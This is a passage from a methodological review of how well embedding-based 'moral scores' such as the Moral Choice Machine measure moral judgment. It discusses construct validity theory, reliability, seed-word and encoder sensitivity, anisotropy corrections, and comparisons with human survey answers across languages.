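| Wrongness, embedding | (0.80) | | | |
| Unpleasantness, embedding | 0.35 | (0.80) | | |
| Wrongness, human rating | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.70) | |
| Unpleasantness, human rating | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.35 | (0.70) |

The two values of 0.60 compare the same trait across different methods. They are the convergent evidence, so they have to be high. The two values of 0.25 compare measures that share neither trait nor method, so they should be the lowest in the table. The values of 0.35 compare different traits within one method and should also be clearly below 0.60. The gaps between 0.60 and the lower values are the discriminant evidence. The low values don't have to be zero, since people find many wrong acts unpleasant. Campbell and Fiske add that the traits should relate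 to one another in the same pattern whatever the method. Two traits are too few to form a pattern, so a full study would include a third, such as rudeness.

Now suppose that both embedding scores measure one general contrast between good and bad words. The two values of 0.60 could stay the same, because general badness overlaps with both kinds of human rating. But the correlation between the two embedding scores might rise from 0.35 to 0.78, and the values of 0.25 might rise to 0.58. A researcher who reported only the 0.60 between the moral score and human ratings of wrongness would report the same result in both cases. Readers would need the rest of the table to see that the "wrongness" score is now hardly distinguishable from the "unpleasantness" score.

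Agreement within one method is weaker evidence still. In a study by Campbell and a colleague, interview measures of people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses correlated at 0.64. On its own, this would have looked like proof of a general attitude to authority. But the interview measure of attitude to the boss correlated at −0.10 with a checklist measure of the same attitude. The agreement that Jentzsch and colleagues found between the Moral Choice Machine and the word association test is open to the same doubt, since both are embedding scores. Campbell and Fiske note that independence is a matter of degree. An encoder trained on people's labels for similar sentences is not fully independent of human raters either.

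### The reliability ceiling

Campbell and Fiske define reliability as the agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible. For human ratings, researchers can split the raters into two groups and correlate the groups' averages. An embedding score is the same every time the program runs, so repeating the calculation is uninformative. It is more useful to vary a choice that should not matter, for example by comparing the scores from one half of the question templates with those from the other.

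Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them. The classical formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Because the true correlation can't exceed 1, reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 should limit the observed correlation to √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. Dividing the 0.60 in the table by this maximum gives an estimated true correlation of 0.80. In the second scenario, the two embedding scores correlate at 0.78 and the maximum is 0.80, so they differ by little more than noise.

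The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If an ambiguous phrase produces similar errors in the encoder's scores and the raters' judgments, the observed correlation can be too high. Reliability also doesn't establish what a score measures, since a count of the letters in each phrase would be perfectly reliable.

### Interpretations and causes

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* treats validity as a property of what people take a score to mean, not of the test. A score from the Moral Choice Machine may be good evidence that writers use a verb in approving contexts but poor evidence that the act it names is permissible. Nobody can judge whether the machine is valid without first knowing which claim the score is supposed to support.

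Messick identifies two threats to any such claim. A measure can leave out part of the construct, as a list of bare verbs leaves out intention and justification. It can also pick up something irrelevant, as the association test does when "vacation" and "vomit" help define the ends of its scale. Messick also considers the consequences of using a score when they result from one of these faults. If a filter blocked advice about surgery because "amputate" had a bad score, that would be evidence against reading the score as a measure of wrongness.

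Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, called validity "a matter of degree, not all or none". Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, gave a starker definition, in which a test is valid for measuring a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations can be evidence of this, but they don't establish it on their own. For example, shoe size correlates with reading ability among primary school children because both increase with age, but measuring children's feet doesn't measure their reading ability.

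The causal view and the network view can disagree about a moral score. Suppose that in some community every act people condemn is also unpleasant to witness, and writers use ugly words for all such acts. An encoder trained on their writing yields a score that tracks condemnation closely. Writers may choose ugly words because they condemn the acts, in which case condemnation affects the score through the words. Or they may choose ugly words because the acts are bloody or smelly, and would do so even if they approved of them.

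Both explanations could produce the same correlations. If the network contains only those correlations, the score passes whichever explanation is true. On the causal view, the score measures condemnation only if the first explanation is true. A defender of the network view would reply that the theory needs another law about acts that are unpleasant but approved, such as amputation, and would test the score on one of those. So the two camps would often run the same experiment, but they would still disagree about whether a good match with the network is validity itself or only evidence of it.

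They also differ about new measures. Cronbach and Meehl hold that nobody can validate a claim about a construct until a network surrounds it. On the causal definition, a score could be valid before anyone had worked out such a network, although nobody could know that yet.

The requirement that the property exist is especially useful here because researchers must say whose property they mean. Philosophers dispute whether wrongness itself is a feature of the world that could cause anything. The disapproval of the people who wrote the training text plainly exists, and it can affect the vectors through their words. A judgment made by the encoder would need an internal state that depends on who did what to whom and why, and differences in that state would have to change the distances. Researchers can't assume that such a state exists, so on the causal view a claim about writers' disapproval starts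 with a considerable advantage over a claim about the machine's judgment.

### The theory in AI evaluation

AI researchers have begun to apply these ideas to benchmarks, the sets of tasks on which they compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They selected these from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, using a keyword search, then a language model, then 29 expert readers. Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, though almost half of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4 per cent presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

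These percentages are approximate. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers tasks that models answer, which are more like prompted ratings than embedding distances. Its recommendations to control for unrelated features that could affect the score and to include reworded versions of the same item apply to both.

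Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to estimate the abilities behind benchmark results. Psychologists often use factor models, which explain many test scores by a few unobserved abilities. Applied to language models, this method tends to produce a dominant "ability" that mostly reflects their size. Principal component analysis has the same problem. Kearns built a statistical model that allows for measurement error and in which a language model's size affects its abilities, which in turn affect its scores. On results from a public leaderboard, it fitted the data more parsimoniously than a factor model and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a model based on principal components.

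Kearns's result gives reason for caution about the moral direction of Schramowski and colleagues. That direction is also a first principal component, and it may reflect some simple property of the verbs, such as how common or how emotional they are. To rule this out, researchers have to measure those properties and include them in the analysis.

A system can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons* (Pita, 2026) examines language models that label texts by topic or moral content, a task close to prompted rating. In one study it discusses, ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged romantic attraction. The model's judgments correlated with the humans' at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. The model and the humans had apparently both mistaken negative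 words for rejection.

Wording can also change the result. When GPT-4 answered a separate yes-or-no question for each moral foundation, it found only about 15 per cent of the comments that human coders marked as being about authority. In another study, it was given all the foundations at once and applied the authority label far too often.

Pita concludes that agreement with human coders shows reliability, not validity. That is slightly too strong on Campbell and Fiske's account, where agreement counts towards validity to the extent that the methods differ. But a model and a person who read the same text with the same instructions are similar enough to share a mistake. Pita proposes splitting a construct into yes-or-no questions, requiring a supporting passage for each answer, and combining the answers by a stated rule. For the care foundation, the questions are whether the text refers to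 suffering, whether a being's welfare is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance on it. Pita has outlined this procedure but not yet demonstrated it from start to finish. Embedding scores have the reverse problem, because their rule for combining numbers is fully explicit but it is hard to tell what the numbers in the vectors represent.

### A theory made for people

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people, and their methods compare many test-takers. A moral score usually comes from a single encoder and varies across actions. A critic could fairly say that reliability, factors and convergent correlations have no clear meaning here.

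Messick answers part of the objection by stating that scores can describe situations, institutions and objects, and he gives the quality of artistic products as an example. Researchers can compare actions as they would compare paintings, and a correlation then shows how closely the differences between actions on one measure match the differences on another.

The objection is stronger against conclusions about how an encoder works. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a causal model of differences between people does not apply to an individual person. Claims about what happens within a person need a model of processes within that person. Likewise, a correlation over 500 actions doesn't show how an encoder produces the score for any one of them. But such processes are easier to study in encoders than in people, because a researcher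 can change one word in a sentence and recompute the score, thousands of times, without the fatigue or memory that would affect a human subject.

Actions also have no natural population to sample from, so researchers choose the list, and their choice can produce almost any correlation. Suppose people rate the wrongness of three kind acts as 1, 2 and 3 and of three violent acts as 7, 8 and 9. A score gives the same six acts 3, 2, 1, 9, 8 and 7. It ranks the acts within each group exactly backwards, but its correlation with the human ratings is 0.86. Researchers who use a list of atrocities and kindnesses therefore need to calculate the correlation within each group as well.

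### The evidence a moral score needs

The checklist below adapts these requirements to moral scores. How much of it a researcher needs depends on the claim. For example, a researcher needs evidence about a model's choices to attribute values to the model, but not to describe writers' attitudes.

| What researchers should show | What would count against the score |
|---|---|
| They name the property, say whose it is, and state whether they measured distances between text embeddings, directions in hidden states or prompted ratings. | They infer a model's judgments from evidence about its training text alone. |
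| The actions include accidents, failed attempts, justified harms and wrongs that sound pleasant. | The list contains little except atrocities and kindnesses. |
| Other reasonable seed words, templates and encoders give a similar ranking, and the reliability is known. | An arbitrary choice reorders the actions. |
| The items that the formula averages measure the same thing. | Templates about politeness and templates about permission rank the actions differently. |
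| The score agrees with independent human ratings, relative to the reliability ceiling, including among bad acts alone. | The agreement disappears once the list contains only bad acts. |
| The score agrees less with unpleasantness, word frequency and phrase length than with wrongness. | An embedding score for unpleasantness predicts ratings of wrongness just as well. |
| A change of intention, justification or victim moves the score in the direction that people's judgments move. | The score follows individual words whatever the sentence means. |
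| If the claim concerns a system's values, the score predicts what that system chooses. | The system's choices have no relation to the score. |
| If anyone acts on the score, its errors do not fall mainly on particular groups or subjects. | A filter based on the score blocks medical advice or neutral text about a minority. |

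## How much the score depends on seed words, templates and embedding model

If a moral score changes when researchers choose different but equally reasonable seed words, templates or encoders, it partly measures that choice. Schramowski and colleagues tested how much it matters which verbs define their moral direction.

### Chosen verbs and random verbs

They drew three random sets of 64 verbs from the 1,000 most common verbs in English, put them into the usual question templates and repeated the principal component analysis. (The main text of their paper mentions 54 chosen verbs, but the supplement lists 64.)

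| Seed verbs | Variance explained by the first component | Correlation with human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 25.64% | 0.78 |
| Random set 1 | 14.59% | 0.64 |
| Random set 2 | 15.48% | 0.60 |
| Random set 3 | 14.11% | −0.01 |

The random sets explain 14.73 per cent on average. The first contains verbs such as "fry", "tap" and "transport" and still gives a moderate correlation, so even the vectors of ordinary verbs may encode a contrast between good and bad. The third includes "kill", "hit" and "confess" but gives no correlation, so a few morally loaded verbs are evidently not enough to produce one. Three draws are too few to estimate how often a random set would fail.

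Other sets of Dos and Don'ts gave nearly the same direction as the original set. Their first components correlated with the original's at 0.92 for a set that shared no verbs with it and 0.95 for one that overlapped. However, the good and bad verbs in all these sets came from lists that Jentzsch and colleagues had ranked with an earlier embedding score. The agreement therefore shows that verbs separated by one embedding score are also separated in another encoder. Verbs that people picked without using embeddings would be a more independent test.

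The correlation with human answers stayed about the same whether Schramowski and colleagues averaged over the ten templates, used the survey's own question or entered the action alone. Individual actions could still have changed rank, because the correlation over a whole list can stay about the same when they do.

### What a share of 25.64 per cent can show

Principal component analysis of 64 points yields at most 63 components, so the average component explains about 1.6 per cent of the variance. At 25.64 per cent, the first component clearly reflects some structure in the seed verbs. What kind of structure it is depends on the verbs. Suppose they form two equal groups whose centres lie a distance D apart, and that the variance within the groups is W, spread over many directions. Then

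share of the first component ≈ (D²/4) / (D²/4 + W)

With D = 2 and W = 3, the share is 25 per cent. If a researcher replaces the milder verbs with more extreme ones and D rises to 3, the share rises to 43 per cent without any change to the encoder. A set of cooking verbs and banking verbs could produce the same figures. The share therefore measures how far apart the seed groups are relative to the variation within them, and evidence that the contrast concerns morality must come from elsewhere. The survey answers that Schramowski and colleagues rely on correlate with the second and third components at only 0.03 and −0.01.

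A few unusual seeds can also determine the first component. In *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) looked for a gender direction in BERT using 25 word pairs such as "man" and "woman". The first component mostly reflected two of the pairs. When they removed those two, the first component summarized the other 23 much better. Researchers who use a moral direction can run the same check by leaving out one or two verbs at a time.

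With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the chosen verbs gave no single dominant direction. The first two components explained 12.11 and 7.86 per cent of the variance. Schramowski and colleagues concluded that better language models have better moral directions. But 12.11 per cent is less than the first component explained for random verbs with the BERT-based encoder, so some of the difference between the encoders probably comes from how each one spreads out verbs in general.

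### Where the contrast may come from

In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) trained the BERT-based encoder on people's judgments about two collections of 570,000 and 430,000 sentence pairs. Annotators had marked whether the first sentence of each pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is sleeping" contradicts "A man is running" if both describe the same scene.

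*Comparison and Combination of Sentence Embeddings Derived from Different Supervision Signals* (2022) describes the training step. The encoder turns the two sentences into vectors u and v. A classifier then predicts the label from u, v and |u − v|, the absolute differences between their corresponding numbers. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce prediction errors, so the vectors come to differ in ways that help identify contradictions.

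Training on contradiction labels could supply the contrast that the moral direction picks up. "Help" and "harm" occur in similar contexts, so an encoder trained only on contexts might place them close together. Contradiction labels would tend to move them apart. The labels would do the same for "arrive" and "leave", and an annotator who marks sleeping and running as incompatible is not making a moral judgment. If this explanation is right, the moral direction is clear partly because of what people know about incompatible descriptions.

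Three findings support this explanation but don't prove it. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), plain averages of token vectors from models without Sentence-BERT tuning mostly failed to give a reasonable moral dimension. The other two findings come from personality research, which Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) review in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*. Cutler and Condon tried many versions of BERT on personality words, and one tuned on entailment data came closest to the structure of human ratings, though they did not investigate why. Hommel and Arslan found that embeddings rarely give negative correlations between opposed questionnaire items, such as "I am meticulous" and "I am rather careless". They relabelled contradictory sentence pairs as negatively similar and retrained their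 model, which seems to have helped.

This explanation doesn't easily account for the Universal Sentence Encoder, which was also trained partly on labelled data but showed no dominant direction. A direct test would be to train two encoders that differ only in whether their training data includes the contradiction pairs, and compare their moral directions.

### Reliability coefficients for embedding scores

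Researchers have measured the reliability of embedding scores for gender, depression and personal values, which gives some idea of what to expect for moral scores. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained word vectors on three bodies of text with two algorithms, repeating each training 32 times with different random starting values. They then scored words as male or female with 23 pairs of seed words. Their main measure was the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when repeated measurements give nearly the same result and near 0 when they have little in common.

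Most words had a coefficient above 0.6 across the repeated trainings, though coefficients were lower for rare words. Three scoring formulas gave similar results over whole lists of words, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.92, but agreement was generally low on how a single word's score varied from one seed pair to another. The choice of training algorithm accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in this agreement. Two formulas can therefore support the same general conclusion but be unreliable for a claim about a single word or action.

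Sentence embeddings have a similar problem. In *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026) scored people's descriptions of their own mood along a line from low to high depression. They defined the line with either single words, such as "happy" and "sad", or whole questionnaire items. To measure reliability, they split each description in two and compared the scores of the halves. The single-word line had a reliability of 0.89 when people picked words from a list, but only 0.21 when they wrote a paragraph. For paragraphs, a line built from the items of one depression questionnaire reached 0.55. Its scores for those paragraphs also correlated better with a different depression questionnaire, at 0.57 compared with 0.13 for the single-word line. The moral direction also comes from single verbs, so researchers can't assume that it is as reliable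 for longer descriptions as for short phrases.

Pellert and colleagues compared five embedding models, including an experimental Gemini model from 2025, on 57 statements about 19 personal values. They treated each number in an embedding as one respondent's rating and calculated Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how strongly the items of a scale correlate with one another. The average alpha ranged from 0.57 to 0.77 across the models, compared with 0.70 for human respondents and −0.05 for random vectors. The models differed more on some individual values, such as humility, for which alpha was 0.46 in the best model and −0.05 in the worst.

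The same coefficient could be calculated for the ten templates of the Moral Choice Machine, but a high value would be easy to overinterpret. For k templates with an average correlation of r between them,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

if all the templates have equal variance. Ten templates that correlate at only 0.3 on average reach 0.81, which most researchers would call good. Templates about politeness could therefore rank actions quite differently from templates about permission without alpha giving any warning. The individual correlations are more informative.

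### Proofs against the association test

Some problems with the word embedding association test follow from its formula. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that word frequency can make a neutral word look biased. With one seed word x at the good end and one seed word y at the bad end, the score of a word w is

(w · x / |x| − w · y / |y|) / |w|

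Suppose w has length 1 and is equally related to the seeds x and y, with w · x = w · y = 2. If x has length 4 and y has length 5, the score is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, although it should be zero. Lengths do differ between words, because the squared length of a word vector varies with the logarithm of the word's frequency. The proof covers GloVe and skip-gram, and assumes that the vectors reproduce the word statistics exactly.

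The error is usually small for gender because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common. Ethayarajh and colleagues name pleasant and unpleasant words as a case where we can't assume this, and Jentzsch and colleagues used those words as seeds for their first moral score. The moral direction uses a plain dot product, so it doesn't divide by the lengths of the seed vectors, but its scores do depend on the length of the scored text's vector.

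The test's effect size is also provably 2 or −2 whenever the two groups being compared contain one word each, however small the difference between them, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to make "door" score as significantly more male than "curtain" with the seeds "masculine" and "feminine", and as significantly more female with "woman" and "man".

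Larger groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose both words in one group score 0.02 and both words in the other score 0.01. The group means differ by only 0.01, but the effect size is 2 because the scores within each group are identical. If the scores are 0.5 and 0.1 in one group and −0.1 and −0.5 in the other, the means differ by 0.6 but the effect size is only 1.66. Schröder and colleagues found the same pattern in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, where the set of job titles that separated male from female stereotypes more clearly had the lower effect size. They also proved that the effect size can be zero even when individual words have clear associations.

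Scores for single words have a different defect. Each one is the word's cosine with the semantic axis, multiplied by the length of that axis (with the seed vectors scaled to length 1). Schröder and colleagues showed that this length varies between models. With 25 gender pairs it was 0.198 in one model and 1.123 in another. A word at the same angle to both axes, with a cosine of 0.5, would score 0.10 in the first model and 0.56 in the second. (They also report a length of 5.206 for a third model, which can't be right for vectors scaled in this way, since the maximum is 2.)

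The choice of seed words also affects the score. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) compared the association test's 50 pleasant and unpleasant words with many other lists, and found that results from such a small set can be misleading.

### The narrow cone and the whitening correction

In many language models the vectors lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) averaged the cosines between 2,000 random vectors from each of seven models. The average was 0.06 for word2vec, 0.19 for GloVe, 0.82 for BERT and 0.997 for GPT-2. In GPT-2, therefore, the differences that an association test relies on are mostly in the third decimal place, where a few dominant directions can outweigh everything else.

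Their correction, called whitening, replaces each vector x with

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of a large reference sample and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vectors vary together. Subtracting μ removes what all the vectors share, and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) shrinks the dominant directions and stretches the weak ones until all have equal variance. After both steps, the average cosine was at most 0.04 in every model.

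Ono and colleagues ran ten association tests on the seven models before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Some also changed sign. In GPT-2, weapons were closer than musical instruments to pleasant words before whitening (effect size −0.87), but afterwards the instruments were closer, as expected (1.05). The earlier result would make any moral score from the unwhitened vectors hard to trust.

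Whitening doesn't always improve embeddings. It raised GPT-2's correlation with human ratings of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62 on one benchmark, but four of the seven models did significantly worse on a sentence benchmark, which is closer to what a moral score needs. In one version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, whitening reduced the effect for instruments and weapons from 1.47 to 0.15. A narrower cone doesn't reliably mean that more results change significance. The ordinary RoBERTa model had an average cosine of 0.95, but only one of its results did. Ono and colleagues did not test Sentence-BERT or any embedding model from 2025 or 2026.

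Pellert and colleagues used a simpler correction on newer models, subtracting only the average embedding of all the questionnaire items. In one model, this widened the range of correlations between personality items from 0.14 to 1.19. The correction makes opposition between items visible, but it also makes each score depend on which other items are in the set.

### Before comparing two models

Raw scores alone can't show that theft scores as more wrong in one encoder than in another, because the difference may come from the length of the axis. Researchers should use the same actions, seeds and templates for both encoders and express each score relative to a shared reference list, for example as a rank or in standard deviations from the list's mean. They should also report the average cosine between random texts in each encoder and show that the result holds with and without a correction such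 as whitening.

The difference between the encoders should then be larger than the differences that other reasonable seeds and templates produce within each one. If theft moves ten places when "cheer" replaces "smile" among the seeds, a gap of five places between two encoders isn't good evidence that the encoders differ. Explaining a real gap is harder still. *semanticfa* (2026), a software package for analysing questionnaires with embeddings, used three sizes of Qwen3, an embedding model from 2025. The larger Qwen3 models also have longer vectors, so comparing them can't separate the effect of model size from that of vector length.

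Scoring texts from two chatbots with the same encoder puts the scores on a common scale, but researchers still need to check whether another encoder would reverse the result. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), a study of answers to questions about bird flu, has a suitable design for this. It repeats the analysis with four embedding models, calculates how well they agree, and runs everything with and without common function words. The last check is essential for moral scores because many standard lists of words to remove include "not".

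## How closely the scores match human moral ratings

A moral score that is consistent across seed words and encoders may still rank actions differently than people do. The best-known evidence comes from two surveys that Schramowski and colleagues ran to check their moral direction. The surveys are from 2021 or earlier, but later researchers have reused the answers to test encoders in other languages.

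### Two surveys of yes-or-no answers

In the first survey, 29 volunteers aged 18 to 35 answered 117 yes-or-no questions, such as "Should I kill time?", at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Of these, 23 contained a bare verb, 82 added context to a verb, and 12 used "be", "become" or "have", which mean little on their own. In the second survey, 282 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered the same questions. Schramowski and colleagues removed people who failed control questions or gave the same answer almost throughout, which left 234. Most of them lived in Brazil, India, Britain, the United States or Canada.

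The human score for each question was

human score = 2 × (share of people who answered yes) − 1

so it runs from −1, when everyone says no, to 1, when everyone says yes. The moral score correlated with it at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the crowdworkers. In terms of shared variance, that is about 61 and 62 per cent.

The human score measures how many people object to an act, not how strongly. If everyone answers no to both lying and murder, the two acts get the same score. People may also answer a "should" question with practical advice instead of a moral judgment. For example, all the students said yes to having savings, which is prudent but hardly a moral duty.

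The crowdworkers' answers are also noisy. Their score was −0.8 for killing people and −0.6 for harming people, which means about one in ten and one in five said yes. Most of those who said yes had probably answered carelessly or misread the question. Such errors need not lower the correlation, because if a fixed share of people answer at random, every human score shrinks by the same proportion.

Schramowski and colleagues also tested whether context changes people's answers. The absolute differences between the human scores for a bare verb and for a phrase containing it were significantly above zero. But absolute differences can't be negative, so chance variation among 29 people would also put them above zero. The scores for individual phrases are more convincing. Among the students, "killing" scored −0.9 and "killing time" scored 0.3.

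### Hits and misses on single actions

The following actions are among the examples that Schramowski and colleagues published.

| Action | Moral score | Students | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Stealing | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
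| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Having a gun | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Having a gun to hunt animals | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The moral score for "killing time" is close to both human scores despite the verb "killing", which is a clear success. The method clearly fails on "eating meat", which scores the same as stealing even though the students were evenly split and about nine in ten crowdworkers approved. This may be because many of the people who write about whether to eat meat object to it, so text would overstate the disapproval.

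That explanation doesn't work for "helping old people", which hardly anyone objects to. Adding "old people" lowers the moral score for helping from 0.5 to 0.1, while human approval stays the same or rises slightly. Perhaps the encoder associates old age with illness and decline. If so, we would expect this error from a score that measures word association, but not from one that measures moral judgment.

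The gun questions are more informative because they add a reason. Both groups of people were more accepting of a gun for self-defence than of a gun with no stated purpose, but the moral score fell from −0.4 to −0.7. Hunting also lowered the score, although the students objected much less to a hunting gun. With "to kill people", it fell to −0.9. All three purposes therefore lowered the score, but by the students' answers, two of them should have raised it. These are only three phrases, but changing the justification is one of the best ways to tell judgment from association.

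Schramowski and colleagues also had BERT fill in the missing word in sentences such as "Harming strangers is a … behaviour". They excluded "common" as too general, and the most likely remaining words for harming strangers were "dangerous", "normal" and "natural". The moral score for the same act was −1.0. A score computed from a model's vectors and the words the model predicts can therefore give different impressions of what it has learned, even for an act that almost everyone condemns.

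### Shared methods and selected verbs

Before they had survey answers, Schramowski and colleagues checked the Moral Choice Machine against the word embedding association test in their 2019 paper on BERT's moral compass. The correlation was 0.88 with the BERT-based encoder, up from 0.73 in the earlier comparison. They concluded that better language models also represent moral values more accurately.

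Neither figure uses human ratings, so some of the agreement may come from the shared method. The rise is at least as good evidence that the newer score follows word association more closely.

Schramowski and colleagues replaced one of the embedding scores with people's survey answers, but they still used embeddings to select some of the verbs. They took five highly positive and five highly negative verbs from the earlier ranking by Jentzsch and colleagues, and added 13 from in between. Every survey verb except "acknowledge" is also among the verbs that define the moral direction. This overlap is less serious than training a model on its test questions, because principal component analysis doesn't use the survey answers. But the analysis defines the direction as the line along which the chosen verbs differ most, so phrases built from those verbs are an easier test than phrases built from verbs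 that were selected without any embedding score.

Extreme items can also inflate a correlation. The published examples include 26 actions with rounded scores, enough to see how much this matters. The students approved of ten of the actions, disapproved of 15 and were evenly split on eating meat. The correlations within each group follow.

| Scores compared | All 26 actions | 10 approved | 15 disapproved |
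|---|---|---|---|
| Moral score and students | 0.90 | −0.15 | 0.39 |
| Moral score and crowdworkers | 0.85 | −0.02 | 0.34 |
| Students and crowdworkers | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.44 |

The high overall correlations come mostly from the gap between the approved and disapproved actions. Among the 15 disapproved actions, the moral score agrees only modestly with people's ratings, but the two groups of people agree with each other barely any better. The students' scores for 14 of these actions lie between −1.0 and −0.7, so their yes-or-no answers leave little variation to predict.

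Among the approved actions, the moral score has no useful relation to people's answers. It is highest for greeting a friend (0.8) and much lower for having savings or having fun, which all the students approved of. "Greet" is one of the seed verbs, as are "smile", "hug" and "cheer", so the top of the scale may represent friendliness more than approval. Ten examples are too few for a firm conclusion, and the correlation of 0.87 between the two groups of people depends heavily on both groups' weaker approval of killing time. Even so, this is the pattern we would expect if the score separates good acts from bad ones but can't be used to rank the good ones.

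### The case against a purely word-based reading

Despite these problems, two of the results are hard to explain if the score only adds up the associations of separate words. When Schramowski and colleagues repeated the comparison with plain averages of GloVe word vectors, the scores correlated only weakly with the students' answers. The Universal Sentence Encoder did better, and the BERT-based encoder did best. The three methods rank in the same order on a benchmark of sentence similarity, where they scored 61, 71 and 77 per cent.

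"Killing time" leads to the same conclusion. The verb alone scores −0.9, but the phrase scores 0.4. If a phrase's score were the average of its words' scores, "time" would need to score 1.7, and no action in the surveys scores close to that.

The GloVe comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two models differ in more than how they combine words. GloVe was trained on different text from the BERT-based encoder and was not trained on labelled sentence pairs. To isolate the effect of combining words, researchers could score each word of a phrase separately with the BERT-based encoder, then compare the average with the score for the whole phrase. If the average matched human answers almost as well as the whole-phrase score, the improvement over GloVe would come mainly from better vectors for single words.

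The second result comes from ETHICS, a large collection of moral scenarios that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built with crowdworkers. Schramowski and colleagues extracted 966 pairs of statements in which a small change makes an acceptable act unacceptable. The moral score was higher for the acceptable statement in 84.16 per cent of the pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers had not trained the score on any ETHICS examples.

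Some of these pairs are a problem for the word-based reading. In one pair, someone shoots a gun at either a paper target or a person. "Person" is not a negative word, so a correct answer suggests that the encoder represents the combination of a gun and a human target. In another pair, the speaker hides either during a game of hide and seek or from a partner who is mad about being cheated on. Here the words "mad" and "cheated" reveal the answer. The overall accuracy doesn't show how many pairs are of each kind. A word-by-word baseline on the same 966 pairs would show how much of the 84 per cent accuracy depends on words like these.

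### Five languages, one set of human answers

*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* extended the comparison to Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. The researchers machine-translated the verbs and question templates, computed a moral direction in each language, and correlated the scores with the survey answers that Schramowski and colleagues collected. They used both XLM-R, a language model trained on many languages, and a separate model for each language.

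| Encoder | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, plain average of token vectors | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Single-language models, plain average | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R, trained on sentence pairs | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Single-language models, trained on sentence pairs | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

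With plain averages, most of the scores have little or no correlation with human answers, though Chinese is an exception. After the models are trained on sentence pairs, the correlations range from 0.74 to 0.86. In English, XLM-R's correlation rises from −0.30 to 0.86.

The training pairs have the same kinds of contradiction labels that may sharpen the moral direction in the BERT-based encoder. The pairs in the other four languages are translations of the English pairs, so all five encoders may partly reflect what English-speaking annotators considered incompatible.

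The correlations also don't show that the models have learned the norms of five cultures. Every correlation uses the same human answers, and Schramowski and colleagues had not surveyed Arabic or Czech speakers specifically. A correlation of 0.77 for Arabic means the Arabic scores resemble the opinions of an international crowd. A model that had learned norms particular to Arabic speakers might have produced a lower correlation. The researchers acknowledge that the survey questions were not designed to reveal cultural differences.

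They then looked for errors in German-English and Czech-English film and television subtitles. A sentence and its translation should get similar scores, so for each comparison of models they inspected the 500 pairs with the largest differences. Many errors came from single words. The English models gave "Traitors like you!" a positive score, probably because "like you" sounds friendly, while the German version correctly got a negative score. In XLM-R, "They're dying to meet you" scored −0.31.

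Other errors came from confusion between languages. "Pures Gift", German for "pure poison", scored 0.65 in XLM-R, presumably because of the English word "gift". Czech phrases with "vrah" ("murderer") also scored positive, possibly because the word resembles the Russian for "doctor". Some errors have no obvious cause, such as the score of 0.90 for the German for "I'll strangle you!"

The researchers looked for the worst cases, so these examples don't show how often such errors occur. But the German version of XLM-R correlates with human answers at 0.81, so a high correlation on short, familiar phrases evidently doesn't prevent gross errors on ordinary sentences.

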